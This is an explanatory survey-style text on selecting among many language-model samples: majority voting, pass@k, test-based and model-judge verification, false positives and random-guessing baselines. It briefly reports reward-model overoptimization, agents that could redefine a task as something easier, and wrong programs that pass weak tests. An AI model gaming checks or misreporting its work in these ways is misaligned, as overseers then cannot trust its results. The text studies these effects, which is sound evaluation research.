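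Taking more samples can lower the accuracy of a vote. This happens with the problem in the table, and with any problem whose most likely answer is wrong but whose right answer sometimes appears. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an introductory text, is therefore wrong to state that accuracy "improves monotonically with N", the number of samples. Its own explanation includes the missing condition, that a right answer given only 30% of the time can win the vote if the incorrect answers are diverse. The guide also reports that a vote of 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

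A vote also requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. This is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options but harder for programs, which is why AlphaCode grouped its programs by their outputs. Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verified Answers*, do something similar for operations research, where a model reads a description of a problem, such as planning production, and writes a program to find the best solution. Two correct programs can look quite different, so they run every program and group those whose optimal values agree to within a millionth. A program that encodes the wrong problem may still run and return a plausible value, and if several samples make the same modelling mistake, their votes go to the same answer.

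### Votes in released sampling logs

Bay and Yearick compared pass@k with the vote in sampling logs that other teams had released. The first log, from Brown and colleagues, held 10,000 samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each of 128 GSM8K problems. Pass@k reached 100% and the vote levelled off at 87%, so for about one problem in eight the right answer was among the samples but did not win the vote. They could not repeat the comparison on the MATH log because their software extracted numbers and could not read that dataset's answer format.

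The gap is much smaller on GSM8K than on MATH because the model gets most GSM8K problems right most of the time. Brown and colleagues counted 84 of the 128 problems on which at least three quarters of the samples were correct, and on such problems a vote over many samples is almost certain to be right. The 100% is also slightly inflated because it includes the problem with the mistaken answer key. The 8-billion-parameter model, unlike the 70-billion one, sometimes gave the key's wrong answer.

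The second log comes from Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, who sampled Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 256 times on each problem of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Pass@k reached 88%, while the vote reached 45% at about 64 samples and changed little after that. The vote therefore recovered (45 − 27) / (88 − 27), or about 30%, of the gain that pass@k showed over a single sample.

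The vote chose the right answer on 45% of the problems in this log, but the model was right more than half the time on only 20%. On the other 25%, most samples were wrong, but no single wrong answer was as common as the right one. Many samples also gave the same answers. Bay and Yearick computed an "effective number of answers" for each problem, which equals the number of different answers if all are equally common and is lower if a few dominate. The median was about 13 for 256 samples. With so few effective answers, one that appears in 1% of samples is unlikely to win the vote.

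*When More Sampling Hurts* is a preprint, and its two models are small and date from 2024. The argument for a limit on voting accuracy applies to any model, but the level of that limit varies by model, and a 1-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics is close to a worst case. The title also overstates the results, since voting accuracy stopped rising in both logs but Bay and Yearick do not report that it fell substantially.

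They also conclude that ten thousand samples of one problem reveal little about the next, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. If ρ is the correlation, across a benchmark, between the correctness of two samples of the same problem, then n samples per problem are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent samples when estimating the model's average accuracy. They found ρ to be between about 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 samples are equivalent to about two. This limit applies when estimating accuracy on problems of that general kind. For the 128 problems themselves, the 10,000 samples measure both pass@k and the vote very precisely. A team that wants to know whether a gap of a given size holds beyond its benchmark should add problems instead of samples.

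### When more votes lower accuracy

Benchmarks mix problems where voting helps with problems where it hurts, so overall accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added. Suppose that half of a benchmark's problems are like the one in the table, and that the model is right 90% of the time on the other half. One sample scores 60% on average. A vote of six scores 69%, because the easy half is almost always right and the hard half has improved slightly. A vote of 100 scores 56%, and accuracy approaches 50% as the number of votes grows. At that limit the recovered share is −25%, because the vote does worse than a random pick. The "modal ceiling" is a limit that accuracy approaches, sometimes from above, and the best number of votes may be small.

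*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looks for this effect problem by problem. It calls a problem a backfire if a vote over 64 samples has lower expected accuracy than a single sample. The test set was GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 hard science questions with four options each. According to Althoubi (2026) in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, voting backfired on 56.6% and 65.7% of the questions for two small models. The format probably contributes, because with only three wrong options, wrong answers cannot scatter as they do in open-ended mathematics. When a model is usually wrong on a question, its most common answer therefore tends to be wrong too.

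These percentages are shares of problems, so they do not mean that voting lowered the total score. Suppose a model answers ten questions. On six, it is right 20% of the time and its most common answer is wrong. On the other four, it is right 60% of the time. A vote over many samples lowers accuracy from 20% to 0% on each of the six and raises it from 60% to 100% on each of the four. Voting hurts on most of the questions, but average accuracy still rises from 36% to 40%.

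A system could avoid the harm if it knew which problems to vote on. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* tested whether a system could identify those problems from a few samples, using either how much the answers agreed or how uncertain the model was about each token. Neither signal identified them. Agreement can be high even when the answer is wrong. Althoubi cites a study by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. That figure is rough because the data came from students' separate experiments, with no record of the exact model version.

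*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) reports that on modern models the gains from voting level off early, and that in some configurations accuracy declines at high sample counts. It suggests that the extra samples add noise on problems the model had already solved. Althoubi's measurements make this unlikely as a general explanation. In every combination of model and benchmark he tested, when most of the eight samples were correct, the vote was wrong at most 0.2% of the time. A better explanation may be problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, since the limit theorem predicts a decline on those.

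If the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples will not help, and the system needs evidence from a different source. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) compares three sources on 150 recent contest questions. The system first takes a vote over 16 samples. It then collects eight more responses and changes its answer only if enough of them agree on a different one. The eight responses can be more reasoning from the same model, programs that the model writes and the system runs, or reasoning from a second model. In the paper's example, the vote chose 9, but seven of the eight programs returned 83, which was enough to override it. More reasoning from either model did not change the answer.

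### Has the gap narrowed on reasoning models?

Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, are right on one attempt much more often than the models in these logs. Hariri and colleagues drew 80 samples per problem from one of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, on mathematics contests from 2024 and 2025. Pass@80 was 91.67%, and the vote scored 78.33%.

| Model | Problems | Samples per problem | Vote | Pass@k | Gap in points |
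|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 128 from MATH | 10,000 | 41.4% (most improved of three selectors) | 98.4% | 57 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 128 from GSM8K | 10,000 | 87% | 100% | 13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 256 | 45% | 88% | 43 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | Contests, 2024–25 | 80 | 78.3% | 91.7% | 13 |

The rows differ in model, problems and number of samples, so the table cannot isolate the effect of better models. The gap is 13 points on contest problems, compared with 43 and 57 on MATH, even though contest problems are generally harder. This is mostly because the Qwen model starts from a high pass@1, which appears to be about 75.6% and leaves at most 24 points for any selector to gain. The vote gained less than three of the 16 points between pass@1 and pass@80, or about 17%, compared with 30% for the 1-billion-parameter model on MATH-500. These figures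 therefore give no sign that voting has become better at finding the right answer.

Althoubi's experiment gives a fairer comparison because it changes only whether the model reasons. The Qwen3 models can run with their reasoning mode on or off, using the same weights. Althoubi tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions on five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. He also ran four other models, two that reason and two that do not.

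Reasoning made the wrong answers more alike. Althoubi measured this as the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. For example, if a problem has four wrong samples and three agree, three of the six pairs match and the figure is 50%. Turning reasoning on raised the average in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion model on MATH-500, it rose from 38% to 51%, and the number of different answers fell from 522 to 339. Because a reasoning model fails on fewer and harder problems, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough such problems, and the average rose in all nine.

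Wrong answers that agree more often are harder to outvote, which on its own should make voting less accurate. But reasoning also reduced the number of problems where this agreement matters. The share of problems with fewer than half of the eight samples correct fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. On those problems, the vote was right 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models, though the difference could be due to chance.

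The two effects roughly cancelled. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but in both groups it removed about a quarter of single-sample errors. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of the errors for reasoning models and 9% for the rest. These fractions are lower bounds on the recovered shares, because they compare the gain with a perfect score instead of pass@8, which cannot exceed 100%.

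In the same data, the gap has become small on older benchmarks. The reasoning models had about 4 to 5 points left to gain on MATH-500 after one sample, so the vote cannot have trailed pass@8 by more than about 4 points. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the vote trailed pass@256 by 43 points on the same 500 problems. Part of that difference comes from drawing 256 samples instead of eight, but most comes from problems that current models get right. All the models in these comparisons are open, and none has more than 32 billion parameters.

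Some of the loss is avoidable. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown, a puzzle that involves combining four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Pass@1 was 59% and pass@32 was 91%. Korman reports a "selection accuracy" of 75.3% for majority vote. This figure isn't comparable with the 91%, because another selector in the paper scores 96.9% on the same measure, and no selector can beat pass@k on the same problems and samples. The measure probably counts only problems with at least one correct sample, in which case the vote failed on about a quarter of the problems it could have got right. A Countdown system doesn't need to vote, because it can check whether each sample's expression equals the target and return one that works.

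For problems without such a check, one method that takes little extra compute is to give more weight to votes in which the model seems more confident. Althoubi tried seven versions, with weights based on measures such as the probability the model gave to its answer, the length of its reasoning, or six signals combined. Across 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, none was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted vote returned the same answer as the plain one in 98.5% of cases. When the two differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

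## How much can tests and judges recover?

A vote can only return the model's most common answer. Tests and judges use other evidence, so they can pick out a right answer that appears in only a few samples. They also accept some wrong answers, which limits how much they can recover no matter how many samples the model produces.

Suppose that a system draws samples on one problem and returns one that its checker accepts. Let p be the chance that a single sample is right. The true positive rate, t, is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and the false positive rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A sample is then both right and accepted with probability tp, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). An accepted sample is therefore right with probability

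tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The number of samples does not appear in this formula. Drawing more samples makes the system more likely to have something to return, but it does not make an accepted sample more likely to be right. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the overall chance of returning a right answer from N samples as the fraction above multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = tp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the checker accepts any one sample.

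The last two columns compare two checkers on a hard problem with p = 5%. Both accept 90% of right answers, but one accepts 5% of wrong answers and the other accepts 0.5%.

| Samples | Pass@k | Right answer returned, f = 5% | Right answer returned, f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% | 36% |
| 50 | 92% | 48% | 83% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 49% | 90% |

When wrong samples outnumber right ones by 19 to 1, a checker that accepts 90% of right answers (t) and 5% of wrong ones (f) produces a set of accepted answers that is about half wrong. The checker multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, which is 18 here, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 18:19. If f falls to 0.5%, the multiplier is 180 and the odds become 180:19, which means about 90% of accepted answers are right.

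The same checker does worse on harder problems. If p is 0.5% instead of 5%, wrong samples outnumber right ones by 199 to 1, and even the better checker reaches only about 47%. Pass@k gains most from extra samples on problems that a model solves once in hundreds of attempts, and these problems also need the most accurate checker.

Rejecting right answers usually does less harm than accepting wrong ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) points out that a system can recover from a wrongful rejection by drawing more samples, unless the checker rejects every right answer to the problem. A proof checker accepts no invalid proofs, so f is zero and the limit is 100%, even if it fails to confirm many valid proofs in time.

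With few samples, however, filtering can lower accuracy, because a rejected correct answer may have no replacement. Iyengar analyzed runs of a software repair agent on SWE-bench Verified, with a language model estimating the probability that each patch was correct. A single run solved 32.5% of the issues. Discarding patches that scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because some of the discarded patches were correct. The best policy was no filter with one run, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

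### Checkers that are better on some problems than others

The limit for a benchmark is the average of the limits on its problems. Putting an average false positive rate into the formula can give a very different figure. Suppose p is 5% and t is 90% on every problem, and the checker accepts no wrong answers on half of the problems and 10% on the other half. The limit is 100% on the first half and 32% on the second, so the benchmark's limit is 66%. Using the average f of 5% in the formula gives 49%.

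This spread also affects how quickly success levels off. Iyengar shows that if f is above some fixed positive value on every problem, success approaches its limit exponentially fast. If f is close to zero on many problems, the approach can be much slower, and success may still be rising when an evaluator stops at a moderate number of samples.

Average rates can also mislead because a judge's accuracy may depend on how hard the problem is. Iyengar estimated how much it helps to ask a panel of model judges nine times instead of once about each answer to GPQA science questions. With 64 samples per question, the estimate from average judge rates was a gain of 10.0 percentage points, and the estimate from each question's own rates was 4.6. The actual gain was 4.8.

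### Returning the sample with the highest score

Many selectors score every sample and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. The average accuracy of the scores then matters less than their accuracy for the highest-scoring samples. Iyengar proves that as the number of samples grows, the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among samples with the highest scores. This share can be higher or lower than the share of correct answers among all samples that would pass a score threshold.

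For example, suppose that 5% of samples are right and that a scoring model rates each sample low, high or top. It rates 90% of right answers high and the rest low. Among wrong answers, it rates 0.5% high and 0.1% top. A system that returns any sample rated high or top will level off at 89% correct as the number of samples grows. A system that returns the highest-rated sample will be correct 82% of the time with 100 samples, 35% with 1,000 and almost never with 10,000, because at least one wrong answer will almost certainly have received the top rating by then. The error behind this decline affects only one wrong answer in a thousand, so it barely changes the scorer's average accuracy.

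Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied a similar danger in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model only approximates the quality its designers care about, and optimizing too hard against it can lower the true quality of the output. Stroebl and colleagues note that the limit for accepted samples is different because it comes directly from false positives. If the system returns any accepted sample instead of the highest-scored one, extra samples cannot lower its expected success rate, but they eventually stop raising it.

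### Can a weaker model catch up by passing tests?

Measuring the limit on real programs requires a checker and a better checker to grade it. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python tasks, as the checker, and the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+ as the standard for correctness. They collected at least 200 samples per task from most models on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, then calculated how often a program that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones.

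One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A CodeGen model wrote a function that also converted each number to an integer, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed. Other programs passed the original tests but failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

Among programs that passed the original tests, the share that was correct rose almost linearly with the model's single-sample accuracy, across several families of models. Tasks with poor tests account for much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks in the analysis and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed the original tests were correct.

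From this, Stroebl and colleagues derive a condition under which a weak model cannot match one sample from a strong model by drawing until something passes the checker. The condition holds when the strong model's single-sample accuracy is higher than the weak model's accuracy *among samples that pass*. For example, if the strong model is right 85% of the time and 80% of the weak model's passing programs are right, the weak model will stay at or below 80% even with unlimited free computing. Several of the models they tested met this condition relative to GPT-4o.

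Iyengar finds in the same data that the false positive rate rises with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval+. This looks like the opposite of what Stroebl and colleagues found because the two papers use the term for different quantities. Iyengar measures f, the share of wrong programs that pass, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes are probably subtler, which makes them harder for a few tests to catch, but it makes far fewer of them.

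The formula shows how both can hold. If the tests accept every correct program, the limit is about 95% for a model that is right 85% of the time with f = 31%. The limit is about 88% for a model that is right 10% of the time with f = 1.5%, although the tests catch nearly all of that model's errors.

Whether the condition holds depends on the two models and the tests, and many pairs do not meet it. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) also used the original tests for selection and the extended tests for grading. It compared eight attempts by a Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters to a single attempt by the 32-billion version. The smaller model scored 89.4% against the larger model's 85.1% on HumanEval+, and 77.8% against 77.9% on MBPP+. It also needed about a quarter of the memory and took less time, since a graphics processor can generate several samples in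 parallel in little more time than it takes to generate one.

Only the smaller model used the tests in that comparison. With eight attempts and the same tests, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 89.0% on HumanEval+ and 81.8% on MBPP+. The smaller model therefore lost its advantage on HumanEval+ and fell four points behind on MBPP+.

The limit also applies only to systems that treat all passing samples alike. A system that can tell passing programs apart, for example by comparing their outputs on new inputs as AlphaCode did, may do better than the formula implies.

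### When errors have a cost

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same as no answer. But a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave a system 1 point for a correct program, 0 for returning nothing, and a penalty for a false positive. They varied the penalty from 0 to 8 points and looked for the number of attempts that gave the highest average score, ignoring the cost of computing.

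With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison. With a large enough penalty, it was best not to attempt the tasks at all.

The reason is that easy problems leave the pool first. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval+, in which 58% of the problems are easy and the rest are hard. A sample is correct 87% of the time on an easy problem and 13% on a hard one. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of incorrect ones. The system stops at the first program that passes, so it makes another attempt only if all the earlier ones have failed the tests.

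| Attempt | Chance that the problem is easy | Next program passes and is right | Next program passes but is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 17% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 13% | 22% |

By the third attempt, a passing program is more likely to be wrong than right. If the harm from an error equals the benefit of a correct program, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the benefit, it should stop after one, and if the harm is ten times the benefit, it should make no attempts.

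These numbers don't apply to every model. For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of false positives rose much more slowly with each attempt, so the best number of attempts was much higher, especially when the penalty for errors was small. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference. They also did not measure how large the penalty for a bug would be in any real application, so their results show how the best number of attempts changes with the penalty, but not which number to use in practice.

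### Tests that the model writes itself

Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests, which are rarely available for a new task. Galanti and colleagues compared such tests with model-written ones. They sampled 50 programs per task from Qwen2.5-Coder models on four benchmarks: HumanEval+, MBPP+, recent contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and BigCodeBench, whose tasks involve calls to many software libraries.

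When tests were provided, the system discarded the programs that failed them and returned the remaining program with the highest mean log-probability, a measure of the model's confidence. If every program failed, it returned the one with the highest mean log-probability. The returned program was then graded on separate tests.

When no tests were given, the model wrote about a dozen from the task description. These tests can be wrong, so discarding every program that fails one could eliminate correct programs. The system therefore used CodeT, which groups programs by which tests they pass and favors large groups that pass many tests.

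The following table gives the results for the 7-billion model. The recovered shares are calculated from the scores.

| Benchmark | Pass@1 | Own tests | Given tests | Pass@50 | Recovered share, own tests | Recovered share, given tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 82.6% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 15% | 82% |
| MBPP+ | 69.6% | 77.5% | 78.6% | 87.3% | 45% | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.3% | 28.0% | 33.7% | 37.1% | 56% | 84% |
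| BigCodeBench | 47.9% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 76.9% | 29% | 69% |

The given tests recovered more than the model's own tests on every benchmark, but the difference ranged from 6 points of recovered share on MBPP+ to 67 on HumanEval+. The LiveCodeBench comparison is approximate because the scores with the model's own tests come from a separate set of samples.

A version of the 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 4 bits per parameter showed an even larger gap on BigCodeBench. It scored 67.9% with given tests and 53.5% with its own, or recovered shares of 72% and 24%.

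Few users would have the tests behind the higher scores. BigCodeBench has no public tests, so Galanti and colleagues let the selector use part of the benchmark's own test suite and graded with the rest. The original HumanEval and MBPP tests also belong to the benchmarks. Only the LiveCodeBench examples come with the task. The more realistic figure is 53.5% for a user with a new BigCodeBench-style problem and no tests.

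Even so, the model's own tests were useful. With 50 attempts, the compressed 7-billion-parameter model came within 3.2 points of a single attempt by the 32-billion-parameter model on every benchmark and slightly beat it on two, while using about a tenth of the memory.

On BigCodeBench, selection with the given tests recovered 68% of the possible gain for the 3-billion-parameter model and 69% for the 7- and 32-billion ones. With the models' own tests, the recovered share increased a little with size, from 24% to 32%. Galanti and colleagues conclude from the BigCodeBench results that larger models make correct programs easier to identify. The gap between given-test selection and pass@50 shrank from 10.9 points for the 3-billion model to 5.8 for the 32-billion one, but larger models also have less to gain because they are right more often on the first attempt. The recovered shares take this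 into account.

Reasoning made a clearer difference. In a separate experiment on LiveCodeBench, two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B each made 50 attempts, and the answer was selected using the public examples. Selection raised the score of the version without extended reasoning from 43.8% to 52.6%, which was 12.5 points below its pass@50. It raised the reasoning version's score from 51.7% to 64.6%, which was 3.4 points below. Selection therefore recovered about 41% of the possible gain without extended reasoning and 79% with it. Voting showed no such improvement with reasoning models. A possible explanation is that the reasoning version's wrong programs fail the examples more often, but the experiment did not test this. The 50 attempts took about 6.5 times as long with reasoning.

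### Where the rest of the gain goes

A system can return a wrong program for three reasons. The samples may not include a correct program, the tests may give the same results for right and wrong programs, or the selector may make poor use of results that differ. Galanti and colleagues separated these causes by drawing 500 programs per task from the 7-billion-parameter model.

Galanti and colleagues recorded which of the model's own tests each program passed and failed, and called this pattern the program's signature. Suppose a correct program and a wrong one both pass the first two tests and fail the third, which contains a mistake. They have the same signature, so no selection rule based only on these test results can favor one over the other. The researchers then calculated the score of an ideal selector that always chooses the best signature but cannot distinguish between programs that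 share it.

The gap between CodeT and this ideal selector is the loss from using the test results poorly, and the remaining gap to pass@500 comes from programs that the tests can't distinguish.

| Benchmark | Right program returned | Lost: poor use of results | Lost: tests cannot tell programs apart | No correct program in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| HumanEval+ | 84.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
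| LiveCodeBench | 26.3% | 7.7% | 8.9% | 57% |
| BigCodeBench | 54.7% | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.7% |

On BigCodeBench, a perfect selection rule would add 7 points, but tests that distinguished all the correct programs from the incorrect ones would make another 18.6 points available. On LiveCodeBench, neither would help with most of the failures, because the model wrote no correct program for those problems in 500 attempts.

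The scores with 500 samples are also about the same as with 50, or slightly lower. The two experiments used different samples and sometimes different tasks, so small differences mean little. But ten times as many samples clearly did not improve scores much, as one would expect once selection is close to its limit.

Galanti and colleagues kept the 500 programs from the 7-billion-parameter model but had the 32-billion-parameter model write the tests. CodeT's accuracy changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 points on HumanEval+. They conclude that both models' tests miss the behavior that would expose the wrong programs. They do not report this comparison for BigCodeBench, where better tests could have raised accuracy the most.

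Making better use of test results helped smaller models more on MBPP+. CodeT beat counting passed tests by 6.1 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3.4 points for the 7-billion one, and 0.8 points for the 32-billion one, though the last difference could be due to chance. On HumanEval+, none of the differences was clear.

A model can lose single-attempt accuracy while its pass@k barely changes, and selection can then make up for the loss. Compressing the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model from 16 bits per parameter to one lowered its single-attempt accuracy by 2.2 to 8.3 points, depending on the benchmark, but changed pass@50 by at most 1.5 points. With selection by given tests, the compressed model needed two attempts on three benchmarks and four on MBPP+ to match one attempt by the original. Parameter count had a larger effect on LiveCodeBench, where pass@50 varied by 13.1 points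 among models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a selector cannot recover correct programs that a smaller model never writes.

### Models as judges

Tests require an answer that can be run, such as code. For a science answer or a written argument, a system may have only another model to check it. That judge can be a reward model or a general language model prompted to judge whether the answer is right.

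Judges tend to recover less than tests when both work on the same samples. In Hu's LiveCodeBench experiment, the model's own choice recovered 30% of the possible gain, while the public tests recovered 69%. Judges can still do well on some tasks, as Sunkaraneni and colleagues' model-based selector did on software repair.

Iyengar measured how eight language models judged answers that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct gave to problems from MATH-500. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93% of the right answers but also 51% of the wrong ones, so a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by only 1.8. On a problem the model gets right 5% of the time, a single judge with these rates would raise the limit to less than 9%.

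Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority vote of nine calls, each to a random judge, raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. Iyengar proves that extra calls lower the limit on a problem exactly when they raise acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than acceptance of right answers. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, and the system's overall success hardly changed.

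On GPQA, disagreement among the judges was more useful. With nine calls, they accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones. Success rose by 1.2 points with four samples per question and by 4.8 points with 64.

Weaver, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the scores of many weak verifiers into one. Iyengar tested it on the released data by returning the answer with the highest combined score. On MATH-500, this answer was correct for 86% to 93% of the problems, depending on the number of samples, compared with about 81% for selection by the eight judges. On GPQA, it was correct for about 43% of the questions, worse than the 46% to 49% from a single judge. A combination of verifiers that is the best choice for mathematics can be a poor one for science questions, so a team would need some problems with known answers to check whether it suits their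 task.

A scorer may also need adjusting when the model that writes the answers changes. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. With a fixed passing score, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of 19 reward models. When each model had its own passing score, set so that 90% of its right answers passed, the difference disappeared. The reward models had mostly scored all the larger model's answers higher, right or wrong. A test suite has no passing score to adjust in this way.

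### Judges that run their own checks

A judge that only reads an agent's record of its work may miss errors that are visible in the files it leaves behind. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a judge that inspects those files and runs programs on them. It works in three stages:

1. One model lists the claims in the agent's work. Another derives the requirements from the task description without seeing the agent's work, so that the agent cannot redefine its goal as something easier.
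2. For each requirement, separate model calls propose a check, run it and review the evidence.
3. Ordinary software, not a model, combines the results into a verdict, from "verified" down to "refuted". A check that crashes never counts as a pass.

They tested the new judge on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, with five recorded runs of each. All five runs passed the benchmark's tests on 50 tasks and none passed on three, so the choice of run mattered only on the other 36. The judge chose a passing run on 30 of these. LLM-as-a-Verifier (Kwok and colleagues, 2026), which reads the record of each run and assigns scores, chose a passing run on 24 when it used the same underlying model.

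Of the 180 scores from LLM-as-a-Verifier, 139 were between 0.45 and 0.55, so small differences often decided the ranking. LLM-as-a-Verifier's best published result used a different model and a scoring method based on token probabilities, and it corresponds to about 28 of the 36 tasks. A lead of two tasks over that result is too small to show that running checks is better.

The recovered share depends on how often a random pick would succeed. On each of the 36 tasks, between one and four of the five runs had passed, so a random pick would succeed on between 7 and 29 tasks. A score of 30 is better than random picking anywhere in this range, but a score of 24 might not be. The 30 may be slightly too high, because Sun and colleagues counted a task as a success if any of the runs tied for first place had passed, while a user would have to choose one of the tied runs.

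The six failures had three causes. On two tasks, the judge verified a failed run because it relied on files the agent had left behind. On another two, it read a requirement too literally and refuted the only run that had passed. On the last two, it could not run the decisive check. For one of these, the check required an image model that was unable to run in the judge's isolated test environment.

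The judge can also report problems to an agent while the agent is still working. On Terminal-Bench, this feedback raised the number of tasks one agent solved from 63 to 73 out of 87, but runs took about ten times as long. Each task was run only once with the judge and once without. The improvement is not a gain in selection, because the feedback changes the agent's work.

Sun and colleagues found one case in which the judge correctly rejected an agent's program that had passed the benchmark's tests. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix and a matching eigenvector. The tests checked the answer for only one random matrix of each size. The judge tried 4,083 inputs and found a matrix for which the program's answer did not satisfy the equation in the task description.

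Pass@k would count that program as a success, so its scores can also include false positives. If the official tests accept 0.5% of wrong programs, a model that never writes a correct one still has a 99% chance of appearing to solve the problem in 1,000 attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could see the false positives in their experiment only because they graded with the extended tests. If they had used the original tests for both selection and grading, every program that passed would have counted as correct.

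## Does a high pass@k show that the model can work out the answer?

A model can get the right final answer without solving the problem. If it guesses uniformly at random from m possible answers each time, the chance that at least one of k guesses is right is 1 − (1 − 1/m)^k.

| Possible answers | 1 guess | 100 guesses | 1,024 guesses | 10,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
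| 30 | 3.3% | 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 64% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

The row for 1,000 answers applies to AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Researchers often report pass@k on AIME with about 1,000 samples per problem.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give an example with even fewer possible answers. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems from OMEGA, a collection of generated mathematics problems. The test set has only 30 distinct answers. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model's pass@k was 100%. Random guessing would have scored the same, even among 1,000 possible answers, so this score is no evidence that the model can do probability.

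Real models do not guess uniformly. A model that favors small whole numbers will often guess correctly when the answer is 2 and almost never when it is 5√3/2. The formula therefore gives only a rough baseline, and asking the model to answer without reasoning gives a better one.

The same doubt applies to a result from Brown and colleagues, in which Pythia-160M, a very small language model, solved 0.27% of their MATH problems with one sample and 57% with 10,000. If 57% of the answers were whole numbers below 1,000, someone guessing at random among those numbers would also reach about 57% with 10,000 guesses. That guesser would be right on 0.057% of first tries, about a fifth of Pythia's rate. Pythia's higher rate may mean that it could solve a few easy problems or that it favored common answers such as 1 and 2, and the scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

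### What people found when they read the solutions

Brown and colleagues graded the reasoning in 105 GSM8K solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all of which had final answers that matched the answer key. They read three solutions per problem and grouped the problems by how often the model's answers matched the key. They did not grade the reasoning of Pythia, a weaker model.

| Samples that match the key | Solutions read | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning | Key is wrong |
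|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning was sound in 96 of the 105 solutions. Even on the hardest problems, it was sound in 11 of the 12 solutions for which the answer key was right, although those 12 came from only four problems. This is good evidence that the model's successes on GSM8K were mostly not luck.

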